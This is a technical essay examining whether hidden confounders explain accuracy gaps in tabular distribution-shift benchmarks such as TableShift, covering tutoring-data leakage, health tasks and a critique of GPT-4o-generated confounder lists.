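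They found no clear relation between concept shift and the gap. However, they measured concept shift by passing the features from each environment through a trained neural network and comparing the activations, without using the outcomes from the new environment. This measure would be near zero for the charity's region, where the feature data look the same as in training, so the lack of a relation is not evidence against confounding.

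Another published conclusion needs correction because it is based on averages that cover different tasks. Gardner and colleagues report that robust methods narrow the gap only by lowering in-distribution accuracy, and *Predictors from causal features do not generalize better to new domains* (2024) repeats this for IRM and V-REx. The tutoring task has about 700 training schools, too many for IRM, V-REx and group DRO to be practical, so their averages omit the task with the largest gap, while the averages for ordinary methods include it.

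On the nine tasks that all of these methods completed, the average gap is 4.0 points for the ordinary neural network that the robust methods build on, 4.1 for group DRO, 5.1 for IRM and 6.6 for V-REx. On average, the two invariance methods, IRM and V-REx, did not narrow the gap and were less accurate than the ordinary network in both kinds of environment.

### Ten unfamiliar schools

The tutoring task uses data from ASSISTments, a free web platform for pupils in grades 3 to 12. The dataset has 2,667,776 rows from the 2012–13 school year, each describing one pupil's work on one problem. The outcome is whether the pupil answered correctly on the first attempt.

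The original file has 35 columns, including the outcome and several identifiers. Gardner and colleagues describe the features they took from it only by type: information about pupils, problems and schools, and a detector's estimates of whether the pupil was bored, confused, frustrated or concentrating. TableShift's *Benchmark Datasets* refers readers to the source code for the individual features.

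The training data covers about 700 schools, and ten others are held out. The 11 methods that Gardner and colleagues ran were 92.8% to 94.3% accurate on new rows from the training schools, but only 55.1% to 59.2% accurate on the held-out schools. LightGBM's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 59.1%, the published gap of 34.5 points.

Pupils also answered correctly far more often in the training schools (69.5%) than in the held-out ones (43.7%). Always predicting an incorrect answer would be 56.3% accurate in the held-out schools, and even the best model is only three percentage points better.

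These ten schools also contribute unusually little data, with 2,118 rows in total, or about 212 each, compared with roughly 3,800 for an average training school. Perhaps a few classes tried the platform briefly. The published margin of error, a little over two points either way, is calculated as if every row were independent, but rows from the same class are likely to resemble each other. The result could be quite different with another ten schools, and Gardner and colleagues do not explain how they chose these.

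### What school quality could do

The file has no columns for teaching quality, classroom conditions or equipment, but each can affect hint use or response time as well as correctness, so any of them could confound the correlation. Pupils with good teachers know more of the material, so they ask for fewer hints, respond faster and make fewer mistakes. In a noisy or crowded classroom, pupils may respond more slowly and make more careless errors. A slow computer delays responses, and an awkward keyboard can cause pupils who know the answer to enter it incorrectly.

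A model trained on many schools could then treat quick responses and few hints as signs of a good school. Its predictions would fail in a school where pupils ask the teacher for help instead of the software, or where every response is slow because the computers are old. As with the charity's laptops, the hidden conditions would affect the recorded columns differently there.

A change in the mix of good and weak schools could also produce the gap. Such a change would leave LightGBM's accuracy within each kind of school the same and alter only how much each kind counts toward the overall figure. Accuracy could then fall to 59.1% only if the training data contained some kind of school where LightGBM is right no more than 59.1% of the time. Because its overall accuracy there is 93.6%, schools of that kind can supply at most 16% of the training rows, which is possible among 700 schools.

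The accuracy in the training schools is harder to explain. Always predicting a correct answer would be right 69.5% of the time there, and the models are about 24 points more accurate. In the laptop example, a large difference between good and weak schools improved accuracy by only five points. School quality affects a pupil's chance of answering correctly, but pupils in the same school still get some problems right and others wrong, so something in the table must predict individual answers much more precisely than school quality does.

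### Columns recorded after the answer

Leakage means that the features contain information about the outcome that would not be available when the prediction is needed. ASSISTments' column definitions show how this could happen here. According to its *2012 13 school data with affect*, a score of 1 means the pupil was correct at the first attempt. Its *an explanation on how to interpret our data sets* adds that a pupil who asked for help scores 0. Several other columns depend on the same events.

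| Column | What it records | Relation to the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First action | Whether the pupil began with an answer or a request for help | A request for help means a score of 0 |
| Hint count | Hints requested during the whole problem | Any hint normally means the pupil did not score 1 |
| Attempt count | Answers entered during the whole problem | A second attempt normally follows a wrong first one |
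| Bottom hint | Whether the pupil asked for the last hint, which usually contains the answer | As for hint count |
| First response time | Time until the first answer or hint request | Known only once the pupil has acted |

Hint count and attempt count are final only after the first attempt, and hint requests partly define the outcome. Attempt count reflects reverse causation, because a wrong answer leads the pupil to try again. Response time fits the school-quality explanation best of the columns in the table, because it does not determine the score and equipment could plausibly affect it.

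Some teacher settings are exceptions to this rule and give pupils partial credit based on how many hints and attempts they needed. ASSISTments recommends treating every score below 1 as incorrect, which removes the effect of these settings. A researcher who counted any credit as correct would make the outcome depend on a teacher's choice that no column records. ASSISTments' *FoundationalASSIST* dataset, released in 2026, uses stricter scoring, in which any hint or repeated attempt gives 0, even if the pupil eventually answers correctly.

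A simple rule can now predict the outcome very well by predicting "correct" for every pupil who entered one answer and asked for no hints, and "incorrect" for everybody else. It is wrong only for pupils who gave one wrong answer and stopped. For the rule to match LightGBM's accuracy, these pupils would have to account for 21% of the incorrect rows in the training schools (6.4 of 30.5 points) and 73% in the held-out schools (40.9 of 56.3 points). A change in what pupils do after a mistake could therefore produce the entire gap, even if teaching were equally good everywhere.

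Tutor settings could cause that change. The file has a tutor-mode column that separates ordinary tutoring from tests. If pupils get one attempt and no hints in a test, as the name suggests, a single attempt no longer indicates a correct answer. A model that has this column could learn the difference if the training data include enough tests. Pupils who were only trying out the platform might also give up after one wrong answer, which would fit the small number of rows from the held-out schools.

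The documentation shows that these columns would leak the outcome, but not that TableShift's models used them. The 94% accuracy makes it likely that they did, since it is hard to see how information available before a pupil answers could predict the answer so well. Leakage is therefore the better-supported explanation for most of the gap, though school quality may also partly explain why pupils in the ten schools answered fewer questions correctly.

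Retraining without the columns for hints, attempts and first actions would help separate the two explanations. If leakage is responsible, accuracy in the training schools should fall sharply and most of the gap should disappear. If a large gap remained, school quality would become a more plausible cause. Gardner and colleagues do not report such a test. Some ASSISTments files also include the share of earlier problems each pupil answered correctly, which is known before the assignment begins and would suit the task better.

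### Completion rates at different kinds of college

The college task uses the College Scorecard, a US Department of Education dataset about institutions rather than individual students. The outcome is whether fewer than half of an institution's first-time, full-time students finish a four-year degree within six years. The environments are groups in the Carnegie Classification, which sorts American colleges by type. The held-out groups include seminaries, art and music schools, and larger master's universities. The paper lists six held-out groups, while TableShift's website lists eight.

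The dataset has 124,699 rows, far more than the number of colleges in the country, so the same college must appear in several years. Unless the split kept each college's rows together, a model could do well on new rows from the training groups partly by recognizing colleges it had already seen, which it could not do in the held-out groups.

XGBoost's accuracy falls from 94.2% to 83.0%. The accuracy of CatBoost, a similar boosted-tree method, falls from 95.7% to 88.5%, a drop four points smaller. IRM falls from 87.9% to 74.6% and V-REx from 90.7% to 75.4%. Both of these invariance methods are less accurate than XGBoost in each environment and have a larger drop.

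Reddy and colleagues suggest institutional funding as a hidden confounder, from a list they generated with the language model GPT-4o. A wealthy college can pay for tutoring and student support, which help students finish. Recorded features such as tuition fees and students' entrance-test scores may also reflect the college's wealth. If funding differs between Carnegie groups, a model that learns the relation between fees and completion in one group could predict poorly in another.

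The accuracies show little sign of this. Colleges with low completion rates make up 12.7% of the test rows from the training groups and 31.1% of those from the held-out groups, so predicting that no college has a low rate would be right 87.3% and 68.9% of the time, a gap of 18.4 points. XGBoost's accuracy falls by less, and its advantage over this constant prediction doubles from 7 points in the training groups to 14 in the held-out ones. Most of what it learned still seems useful there, although a confounder could have weakened some of the correlations.

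The outcome also needs checking before anyone looks for a confounder. Gardner and colleagues describe the 50% threshold as roughly the median completion rate, but then about half the colleges should fall below it, not 12.7%. The benchmark may count a missing four-year completion rate as "not low", which would put many two-year colleges in that category. Models would then partly be predicting which colleges report a rate, and differences in reporting between Carnegie groups could create a gap without any difference in funding. If the outcome proves sound, researchers could test the funding explanation as Liu and colleagues tested English ability, by adding each college's spending per student and measuring how much the gap narrows.

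## Predicting health outcomes across insurance, admission and income groups

Socioeconomic status, a person's position by income, education and occupation, is an obvious candidate for a hidden confounder in health prediction. Poor people tend to fall ill more often and see a doctor later, and medical files usually contain little about money. TableShift has four health tasks whose held-out groups might differ from the training groups in socioeconomic status. The published performance gaps are modest, between 4 and 6 points. In the lead-exposure task, the whole gap comes from a change in how common the outcome is. In the intensive-care task, the held-out patients are mostly old, but not necessarily poor.

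### Four tasks and their held-out groups

The readmission task in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* uses records of diabetic patients from 130 US medical facilities between 1999 and 2008. The outcome is whether a patient returns to hospital within 30 days of discharge. The features include diagnoses, medication, time in hospital, and the number of outpatient, emergency and inpatient visits in the previous year. Models are trained on patients from 20 admission sources, such as a doctor's referral or a transfer from another hospital, and tested on held-out patients who all came through the emergency room.

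The mortality task is to predict whether an intensive-care patient at one Boston hospital will die before leaving the hospital. The held-out patients have Medicare, the public insurance that Americans receive at 65, or Medicaid, which is for people with low incomes. The training patients have private insurance or another government scheme, or pay for their own care.

The childhood lead exposure task uses data from a national health survey that includes blood tests. The model has to predict, from questionnaire answers alone, whether a child's blood lead level is above 3.5 micrograms per decilitre, the official reference value. The held-out group is children from families with a poverty-income ratio of 1.3 or less. This ratio is a family's income divided by the official poverty guideline for a family of its size.

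The hypertension task uses telephone survey data from people aged 50 and over to predict whether they have been diagnosed with high blood pressure. The task splits people by body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height. Models train on people of normal weight or below and predict for people who are overweight or obese.

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) reused all four tasks and counted the features in each. The table combines these counts with the published gaps for XGBoost or LightGBM, whichever did better on validation data. The last column shows the drop in accuracy for a rule that always predicts "no", which depends only on the outcome rates.

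| Task | Features | Held-out group | Outcome rate, training → held-out | Published gap (points) | Gap of always predicting "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 46 | Admitted through the emergency room | 41.6% → 49.4% | 5.9 | 7.8 |
| Death after intensive care | 7,491 | Medicare or Medicaid | 8.5% → 12.4% | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| High blood lead | 7 | Poverty-income ratio of 1.3 or less | 2.9% → 8.0% | 5.1 | 5.1 |
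| Hypertension | 18 | Overweight or obese | 40.2% → 58.4% | 4.4 | 18.2 |

### From low income to a second admission

Suppose a woman with diabetes has little money. She puts off seeing her doctor, so her file shows few outpatient visits. When she can't afford enough insulin, she skips doses, her blood sugar rises, and she ends up in the emergency room, which adds an emergency visit and perhaps an inpatient stay to her file. The hospital stabilizes her and sends her home, but a few weeks later she runs out of money again, misses more doses, and is back in the hospital.

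Low income affected both the predictors and the outcome here. It lowered one recorded count, raised two others and made readmission more likely, even though the earlier emergency visit did not cause the later admission. Reddy and colleagues include the main links in this path in their list of possible confounders for the task, namely that socioeconomic status affects visits, prescriptions and whether patients take their medication, which in turn affects readmission. They took this list, too, from GPT-4o and did not test any of these links on the patient records.

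An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 20% of patients from the training sources have trouble paying for medication, and 50% of those who come through the emergency room do. Among patients who have trouble paying, 60% return to hospital and 70% had an emergency visit in the previous year. Among the rest, the figures are 40% and 20%. Within each of these two groups, the earlier visit makes no difference to the risk of returning.

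In the training data, 49.3% of patients with an earlier emergency visit are readmitted, compared with 41.7% of those without one. Both rates are below half, so a model that predicts the likelier outcome predicts no readmission for everybody. It is right 56% of the time in training and 50% in the held-out group. But 55.6% of held-out patients with an earlier visit are readmitted, so a rule that predicted readmission only for them would be right for 55% of the held-out group.

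A hidden difference in ability to pay for medication could therefore produce a gap of about the published size. But the same calculation works for severe illness, which also leads to emergency visits and readmissions. Severity is probably the better explanation for this split, since people go to the emergency room because they are acutely ill, and the recorded diagnoses capture severity only roughly. The file also records who pays the bill, so a model can already infer something about a patient's income.

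The results give little sign that the learned correlations fail. LightGBM's accuracy falls from 65.8% to 59.8%, but the accuracy of always predicting "no" falls further, from 58.4% to 50.6%, so LightGBM's advantage grows from 7.4 to 9.2 points. Some growth is expected, because a constant prediction leaves more room for improvement when the two outcomes are almost equally common. Nastl and Hardt also trained models on 500 random subsets of the features for each of their tasks. If the visit counts did serious harm in the emergency group, some subsets without them should have transferred better than the full table. No subset did so by a significant margin in any of the four health tasks, although random subsets also lose useful columns, which could hide a small benefit from removing the visit counts.

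Two features of the task make the gap harder to interpret. Gardner and colleagues chose the emergency room after trying several admission sources, which probably enlarged the gap. Readmission rates of 42% and 49% are also very high for 30 days, so the benchmark may be counting later readmissions. If it is, patients would have more time to return because of interrupted treatment, but the outcome would not match the task's description.

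### Insurance groups that differ mainly in age

Insurance seems a much more direct indicator of income than the route into hospital. Medicaid is for people with low incomes, so holding out its members should almost guarantee a shift in socioeconomic status. Yet they make up only about an eighth of the held-out group in the mortality task, based on the benchmark's sample sizes. A separate length-of-stay task uses the same 23,944 patients but holds out only those with Medicare. Its held-out group has 13,151 patients, compared with 15,049 for mortality, so the other 1,898 must have Medicaid.

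The other 87% have Medicare, which both rich and poor people receive at 65. The training group includes patients who pay for themselves, some of whom may be unable to afford insurance. The two groups probably still differ in average income, but they must differ much more in age.

The Medicaid patients are also too few to explain the gap. LightGBM is right for 94.6% of patients in the training groups and 88.3% in the held-out group. If it were as accurate for Medicare patients as for the training groups, its accuracy for Medicaid patients would have to be about 45% to bring the held-out figure down to 88.3%. Predicting that every Medicaid patient survives would surely be more accurate than that.

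Age can affect accuracy even though it is one of the features. Because Americans qualify for Medicare at 65, the training data probably contain few people above that age. A tree-based model predicts much the same risk for an 85-year-old as for the oldest patients in its training data, whose actual risk may be considerably lower. This error comes from covariate shift with very little overlap in age, and can occur without a hidden confounder.

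Most of LightGBM's 6.3-point drop in accuracy reflects the held-out group's higher death rate alone. Always predicting survival is 91.5% accurate in the training groups and 87.6% in the held-out group, a drop of 3.9 points. CatBoost's accuracy falls by 4.2 points, only slightly more. The other 2.4 points of LightGBM's drop come from the loss of an advantage over the constant prediction that amounted to about 28 patients in a test set of 890. Fourteen of the 17 methods that Gardner and colleagues ran on this task stayed within half a point of the constant prediction in both groups.

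The shift gap can make an uninformative model look robust. When Nastl and Hardt restricted models to five features that clearly influence mortality (age, gender, ethnicity, height and weight), the gap was smaller than with all features because these models predicted survival for everyone.

Socioeconomic status could still affect mortality in a way that the features don't capture, but the size of the table limits the possibilities. Its 7,491 columns match 104 measurements, such as lactate, heart rate and oxygen saturation, with three columns for each of 24 hours, plus age, gender and ethnicity. For every hour, one column gives the average value, one shows whether staff took the measurement, and one gives the time since the last measurement. Suppose that poverty affects survival only by making people sicker when they arrive, and that these columns fully describe how sick they are. Then P(Y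 | x, u) equals P(Y | x), and the average over hidden groups becomes

> P_e(Y | x) = Σ_u P(Y | x) · P_e(u | x) = P(Y | x)

because the weights add up to one. A change in the share of poor patients would alter the distribution of the measurements, but not the risk of death for a patient with given measurements. Poverty produces concept shift only through influences on survival that the measurements miss. Long-term illness is a plausible one, since the table has no column for earlier diagnoses.

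### Lead exposure below a poverty threshold

The childhood lead task splits children by poverty, so socioeconomic status shifts by design. The accuracy gap is still easy to explain without any learned correlation, as it was for the home-equity loans. All 12 methods that Gardner and colleagues ran scored 97.1% in the training group and 92.0% in the held-out group, the same as always predicting "no", so the change in prevalence accounts for the full 5.1 points.

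Accuracy is a poor measure for such a rare outcome. The held-out test set has 11,466 children, about 917 of them with high lead levels, and a rule that always predicts "no" misses every one. A questionnaire that flagged 2,000 children and found 600 of the 917 would be only 85% accurate, seven points lower than that rule, but far more useful to a clinic deciding whom to test. The trained models may well rank children by risk to some extent, even if all their predicted probabilities are below 50%. Unlike accuracy, a score for ranking or calibration could show whether this ranking gets worse among poorer children.

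The match with prevalence does not rule out confounding either. Lead exposure is more common among poor children, and part of the reason may be missing from the table. Gardner and colleagues name housing built before 1978 as a major risk. The features that Reddy and colleagues mention for this task are age, gender, race, country of birth, marital status and education, none of which describes the home. If poorer children more often live in old buildings, children with the same recorded features have a higher risk in the held-out group, which is concept shift. The published accuracies would look the same if the difference between the groups came entirely from recorded features such as age.

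The fix that worked for Puerto Rico won't work when the data are split at a poverty threshold. Adding English ability as a feature helped there because California's training data included people with every level of English. In the lead task, the training data contain no family below the threshold, so a model given the poverty-income ratio would still have to extrapolate to values absent from training. The same problem affects methods that try to infer a hidden confounder. As Reddy and colleagues point out, the approach of Prashant and colleagues requires every value of the confounder in the test data to occur in training too.

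Building age would be a more promising column to add. Some richer families live in old houses, so the training data would include both old and new homes. If housing is the main missing cause, a model with that column could learn the effect of housing from richer families and apply it to poorer ones.

Splitting data by poverty reflects a real problem, because medical studies often recruit too few poor people. But the split guarantees a difference in poverty that might be small between two ordinary clinics. A performance gap across the split could show that a model trained on richer families fails for poorer ones, but it would not show that differences in poverty explain why models fail when moved between clinics.

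### Hypertension with income in the table

BMI is only indirectly related to socioeconomic status. Money affects diet and exercise, which affect weight, but many rich and many poor people fall on each side of the BMI threshold. The survey data also include income and employment, so the model's inputs partly capture this supposed confounder. Aspects of social position that those columns miss, such as savings or neighbourhood, remain hidden.

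Socioeconomic status can also affect this outcome in two opposite ways. Poverty may raise blood pressure through stress and diet, but people who rarely see a doctor are less likely to learn that their blood pressure is high, and the survey would then count them as not having hypertension. Poor respondents might report more hypertension than rich ones in a region with good access to doctors, and less in a region with bad access. A model could not distinguish these cases from an income column alone.

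Weight is a simpler candidate for the confounder in this task. Being overweight raises the risk of both diabetes, which is one of the features, and hypertension, the outcome, so the split selects directly on a common cause of the two. Even if the table had a BMI column, the training data would contain nobody who is overweight, so this task has the same lack of overlap as the lead task.

The rise in hypertension from 40.2% to 58.4% in the held-out group has a large effect on weak models. One of the robust methods predicts "no" for everybody and loses 18.2 points of accuracy. LightGBM loses only 4.4 points, from 67.8% to 63.4%. XGBoost falls from 67.1% to 58.8%, barely better than the 58.4% from predicting hypertension for everyone in the held-out group. The outcome rates also show that the benchmark's table of label shifts has swapped the entries for hypertension and diabetes, listing a very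 small shift for hypertension and a large one for diabetes.

Gardner and colleagues repeated the training with other random seeds, and the difference between the two tree methods persisted. Both methods used the same data and so were subject to the same unrecorded influences, yet one method's gap was about twice the other's. The size of a gap therefore can't measure how much confounding a dataset contains.

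Reddy and colleagues tried to measure concept shift more directly, as the information that the environment provides about the outcome once the features are known. They report values of 2.03 for readmission and 1.88 for hypertension, higher than their values for covariate shift and label shift. But this quantity cannot exceed 1 bit (0.69 nats) for a binary outcome, so the reported values are impossible in either unit and do not establish how much concept shift either task has.

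### Hiding a column instead of adding one

The hypertension data would allow a better test of socioeconomic status because they already include income and employment. Researchers could reverse the English-ability experiment by training one model with these columns and another without them, then comparing the two gaps. If socioeconomic status matters as a confounder, hiding the columns should widen the gap.

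A split by state would suit this test better than the BMI split, which changes weight far more than income. The survey covers all 50 states, and every state has both rich and poor residents. A model trained in richer states could therefore learn how hypertension relates to income at every income level before predicting for poorer states. Researchers could then compare people in different states who have the same income and other features. If their rates of hypertension still differed, the missing cause would have to be something other than recorded income, such as access to a doctor who would diagnose it.

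For the mortality task, a comparable test would hold out only the 1,898 Medicaid patients and compare them with privately insured patients of the same age. This would remove most of the age difference that dominates the present split. But at a death rate of around one in ten, fewer than 200 of the Medicaid patients would have died, so the test could detect only a fairly large effect of poverty.

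## How benchmark documentation records hidden confounders

In 2025, Reddy and colleagues published the longest list of possible hidden confounders for tabular benchmarks, with 80 entries covering 16 tasks. The language model GPT-4o wrote the entries in response to a prompt, and Reddy and colleagues tested none of them on data. TableShift and WhyShift discuss unmeasured causes much more briefly, and between them they test only one, English ability.

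### Naming a cause, measuring a shift, testing a variable

Anyone with some background knowledge can suggest a possible cause of a distribution shift. Measuring which part of the distribution changed requires data from both environments, but several causes could have produced the same type of shift. A test must include the suspected cause itself, for example by adding it to the table and checking whether the gap between environments narrows.

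Gardner and colleagues explain most of TableShift's splits by describing a situation in which a model would be used on people unlike those in its training data. In the unemployment task, they hold out adults without a high-school qualification, as if a survey had failed to reach them. The school split in the tutoring task simulates a new school joining the platform. For the two intensive-care tasks, they state which insurance groups they held out but give no reason.

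A few of the descriptions mention causes. For a task on food stamps, Gardner and colleagues write that policy differences between states "are a confounder", the only use of that word in their task descriptions. For the public-insurance task, they name spoken language, recent moves, education and discrimination by providers as influences on access to insurance and care. Liu and colleagues tested language as a possible confounder for income, but Gardner and colleagues split the insurance data by disability and did not pursue language.

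They also estimated covariate, concept and label shift for every task, and warned that the estimates cannot show what caused a loss of accuracy. Their concept shift estimates range from 0.01 for the lead task to 47 billion for the task on length of intensive care stay. The scale depends on the neural network trained for each task, so a larger value does not necessarily mean more concept shift.

Gardner and colleagues still tentatively conclude from these numbers that covariate shift, more than concept shift, drives any part of the gaps that label shift and in-distribution accuracy don't explain. That would leave little room for hidden confounders. Their evidence is a correlation of 0.99 across the tasks between the estimates of covariate shift and concept shift. But the two intensive-care tasks produce this correlation by themselves, because both have values above 40 billion on both measures,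 while no other task exceeds 14 million on either. Without those two tasks, the correlation is about −0.13.

WhyShift's measurements are more informative because DISDE compares outcomes as well as features.

| | Possible causes named | Type of shift measured | Candidate tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| TableShift | A few, in the task descriptions | All 15 tasks, but concept shift without using outcomes | None |
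| WhyShift | English ability and unrecorded economic factors, among others | 169 pairs, with DISDE | English ability, on two pairs |
| GPT-4o's tables | 80, for 16 tasks | Eight tasks, in a separate analysis | None |

### The prompt behind the 80 entries

Reddy and colleagues made one table for each of the 16 existing tasks. Fourteen are from TableShift, which has one other task, on home-equity loans. The remaining two predict health-care use and household income relative to the poverty line. Each row of a table lists a hidden confounder, the variables it supposedly affects, and a reason for the confounding. For example, one row for the tutoring task lists school technology as a confounder that affects variables such as hint count and response time, on the grounds that devices and internet connections differ between schools.

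GPT-4o received the names of the outcome, the features and the variable that separates the environments. The features came in four groups that Nastl and Hardt had devised for their own study: causes of the outcome, arguable causes, effects of the outcome, and other correlated columns. GPT-4o had to name possible hidden confounders outside the given variables and explain how each one acts in different environments. The prompt contained no rows of data or model accuracies, so GPT-4o could only draw on general knowledge.

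The request is looser than the definition of a confounder, because it also covers variables that influence only the features or only the outcome. In 27 of the 80 rows, the outcome is not listed among the affected variables. These are all the rows for college completion, tutoring, intensive-care mortality and length of stay, plus four for readmission and one for sepsis. (Five more rows, in the poverty table, list household income instead of the ratio calculated from it.) The stated reason usually mentions the outcome anyway, so most of these omissions are probably careless. Still, a researcher who relied on the list of affected variables would not recognize a third of the entries as confounders.

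The prompt also gives GPT-4o no option to answer that a task has no hidden confounder, and a language model asked for confounders will probably suggest some for any dataset. Researchers could check how much the answers depend on the split by describing the same task to GPT-4o with different environments. If the suggested confounders hardly changed, they would do little to explain why accuracy falls between the environments in the benchmark.

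Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that the lists are not exhaustive, but present them as support for the view that hidden confounding shifts exist and matter in these datasets. The larger problem with that argument is that the listed confounders are unconfirmed. Even a short list would support it if the confounders on it were confirmed.

### Four candidates that keep coming back

Socioeconomic status appears by name in seven of the 16 tables, or eight counting the "regional socio-economic factors" suggested for colleges.

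| Candidate | Tables | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | 7 | Hypertension, diabetes, sepsis, readmission, intensive-care mortality, intensive-care length of stay, health-care use |
| Access to health care | 6 | Hypertension, diabetes, childhood lead, readmission, health-care use, poverty |
| State or local policy | 5 | Food stamps, income, public insurance, unemployment, college completion |
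| Quality of hospital care | 3 | Sepsis, intensive-care mortality, intensive-care length of stay |

The counts show what GPT-4o tends to suggest, not how common these confounders are. All the answers come from one model and one prompt, so a candidate that appears seven times is no better supported than one that appears once.

The tables for the four TableShift tasks that use the American Community Survey are nearly identical. Each has four rows, three of which are local economic conditions, state or regional policy, and cultural attitudes. But only the food-stamps and income tasks split people by region. The public-insurance task splits them by disability, and the unemployment task by education. GPT-4o's output seems to reflect the survey's general subject more than the split.

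### Entries that break the prompt's rules

Some of the hidden confounders that GPT-4o suggests are in the data. For the college task, it suggests admission selectivity and lists the admission rate, the usual measure of selectivity, among the affected variables. In two other tasks, it lists a variable as a cause of itself. For unemployment, it lists "health and disability status" as affecting disability status, and for hypertension, it lists access to health care as affecting health-care access.

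A column can capture only part of what it is meant to measure. For example, two colleges with the same acceptance rate may attract very different applicants, and an entry about that difference would have satisfied the prompt. The diabetes table comes closer to such an entry with "socioeconomic status beyond income", but its explanation mentions education, which is also a column.

Other entries have impossible causal directions. In four of the hospital tables, socioeconomic status affects a patient's age and gender. In two of these, the quality of hospital care also affects age, gender and height. In the lead table, exposure to lead affects a child's country of birth.

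On a more charitable reading, poverty cannot change a person's age, but it can change the ages in the table by affecting who ends up in intensive care. If poor people become seriously ill earlier in life, an environment with more poor patients will have younger patients. This is a real source of unstable correlations, but it works by selecting rows, not by influencing a feature of a given person. Measuring patients' incomes would help with either problem, but correcting for selection would also require information about people who never reached the hospital.

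The prompt's requirement about environments causes the most problems. GPT-4o's suggestion for public insurance is differences in state health policy, but the environments are people with and without disabilities, who live in every state. State policy could still matter if disabled people were concentrated in certain states, or if some states were more generous to them, but the explanation includes neither possibility. It also omits a simpler reason for the shift, that a disability can itself qualify someone for public insurance. The share of people with public coverage rises from 22.4% in the training group to 63.6% among disabled people.

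The environments in the sepsis task are shorter and longer stays in intensive care, but none of the five rows mentions length of stay. Four of them discuss differences between intensive-care units or hospitals, even though Gardner and colleagues found no gap when they split the same data by hospital. GPT-4o also lists hospital infrastructure as a candidate confounder for the two tasks that split patients by insurance, but all those patients were in the same Boston hospital. Doctors there may have treated patients differently depending on their insurance, a separate candidate that GPT-4o lists for the length-of-stay task.

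In another entry, GPT-4o was given only the variable names. It suggested occupation as a hidden confounder for childhood lead exposure, with construction and manufacturing as examples. The people in this dataset are 18 or younger. A parent who works with lead could bring dust home, but the explanation does not mention parents.

The tables can still serve as a starting point. Teaching quality in the tutoring task and housing in the lead task vary between the environments and plausibly affect the outcome. A specialist could strike out the entries that fail these checks and look for data on the rest.

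### Looking for confounding across environments

*Detecting hidden confounding in observational data using multiple environments* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2022) presents a statistical test for hidden confounding that does not require anyone to guess the confounder. It tests for confounding between a treatment and an outcome, such as owning a laptop and passing an exam, using observational data from several environments.

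The test relies on the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which states that a causal system consists of separate processes that neither influence nor carry information about each other. In the laptop example, knowing how a region distributes laptops should reveal nothing about what makes its pupils pass or fail. Karlsson and Krijthe prove that under this principle, certain statistical independencies fail only if an unobserved variable influences both treatment and outcome. Researchers can check these independencies with any suitable test of conditional independence.

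Suppose that regions differ only in their share of good schools. The table shows what happens to the laptop data as that share grows.

| Pupils in good schools | Pupils who own a laptop | Owners who pass | All pupils who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23.5% | 47.7% | 42% |
| 50% | 55% | 72.7% | 60% |
| 95% | 86.5% | 79.5% | 78% |

Laptops have no effect on passing in any region, yet laptop owners pass more often in regions where more pupils own laptops. If there were no confounder and the mechanisms were independent, the share of pupils who own laptops would not help predict the pass rate among owners. Such a pattern therefore suggests that something influences both laptop ownership and passing.

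A comparison of this kind can miss a confounder. The charity's region has the same rate of laptop ownership as the original region, but owners there pass far less often. If every region resembled one of these two, the ownership rate would never vary, and there would be no pattern to find. Finding no violation is therefore weak evidence that a dataset has no hidden confounder.

False alarms are also possible if the mechanisms are not independent. If some regional governments hand out more laptops and also appoint lenient marking boards, laptop owners will pass more often in regions with more laptops, even if nothing within a region influences both a pupil's laptop and a pupil's result. The independence principle assumes that this does not happen. That assumption is hard to take for granted in the census tasks, because many of their environments are groups of states, and the same state legislature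 may set the rules for taxes, schools and welfare.

Before the paper with the GPT-4o tables, its first author, Reddy, had worked with Balasubramanian on measuring the strength of confounding. One of their measures in *Detecting and Measuring Confounding Using Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2024) uses how the averages of two variables move together across environments. In the table above, for example, laptop ownership and the overall pass rate rise together as good schools become more common. The measure assumes that whenever the hidden variable's mechanism changes between two environments, the mechanisms of the variables it influences also change. It can also condition on an observed confounder to estimate how much unobserved confounding remains.

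The measure requires researchers to know in which environments the mechanisms behind the two variables changed. The averages alone would not be enough, because they would also rise together if laptops really improved exam results. TableShift's documentation describes how the environments differ in their members, but not which causal processes differ between them.

Reddy and colleagues cite this earlier work but do not apply its measure to the benchmark tasks. Many of the tasks would be unsuitable because they have too few environments. Each environment provides only one observation of how common a feature is and how the outcome depends on it, so two environments are not enough to show a pattern. Five of the 15 TableShift tasks, including hypertension, childhood lead and sepsis, have only one training environment and one held-out environment. The readmission task has 21 environments, which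 are admission sources, and the tutoring task has about 700, which are schools. The tutoring data would be the most promising, provided that researchers first removed the columns recorded after the pupil's answer.

### A record for the food-stamps task

Food stamps help Americans with low incomes buy food, and the states run the programme. The TableShift task is to predict whether a household received them in the past year. The data cover adults aged 18 to 62 with incomes below $30,000 who live with at least one child. The task holds out one of ten regions, East South Central (Alabama, Kentucky, Mississippi and Tennessee), and uses the other nine for training.

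This task suits a worked record because the same candidate, state policy, appears in Gardner and colleagues' work and in GPT-4o's output. It is less clear whether state policy is a confounder, because eligibility rules affect who receives food stamps but may not affect any of the features. GPT-4o's explanation is that generous or restrictive policies indirectly influence household structure and income. The most plausible version is that some people limit their working hours to keep their earnings below the cut-off. If nobody did this, and the rules had no other effect on the features, state policy would be a missing cause, like the strict marking board, rather than a confounder.

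| Part of the record | Entry for the food-stamps task |
|---|---|
| Candidate | State rules on who qualifies for food stamps |
| Causal path | The rules affect receipt directly. They may also affect recorded income, if people limit their earnings to stay eligible. |
| Evidence that it differs between environments | Programmes and eligibility differ between states, according to Gardner and colleagues, but they do not compare the rules in the held-out region with those elsewhere. |
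| Available proxy | The survey records each person's state. The eligibility rules themselves would be a better column to add. |
| Test performed | None. The estimate of concept shift from Reddy and colleagues, 2.12, is impossibly high, like those for readmission and hypertension. |
| Rival explanation | Receipt is more common in the held-out region (22.0%) than in training (19.1%), perhaps because of greater need. |

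The rival explanation could account for the whole published gap. XGBoost's accuracy falls by 2.4 points, from 84.4% to 82.0%, while a rule that always predicts "no" loses 2.9 points. The gap is also probably one of the larger ones among the ten regions, because Gardner and colleagues picked the largest gap when there was no obvious region to hold out, and they use this task as their example of that situation.

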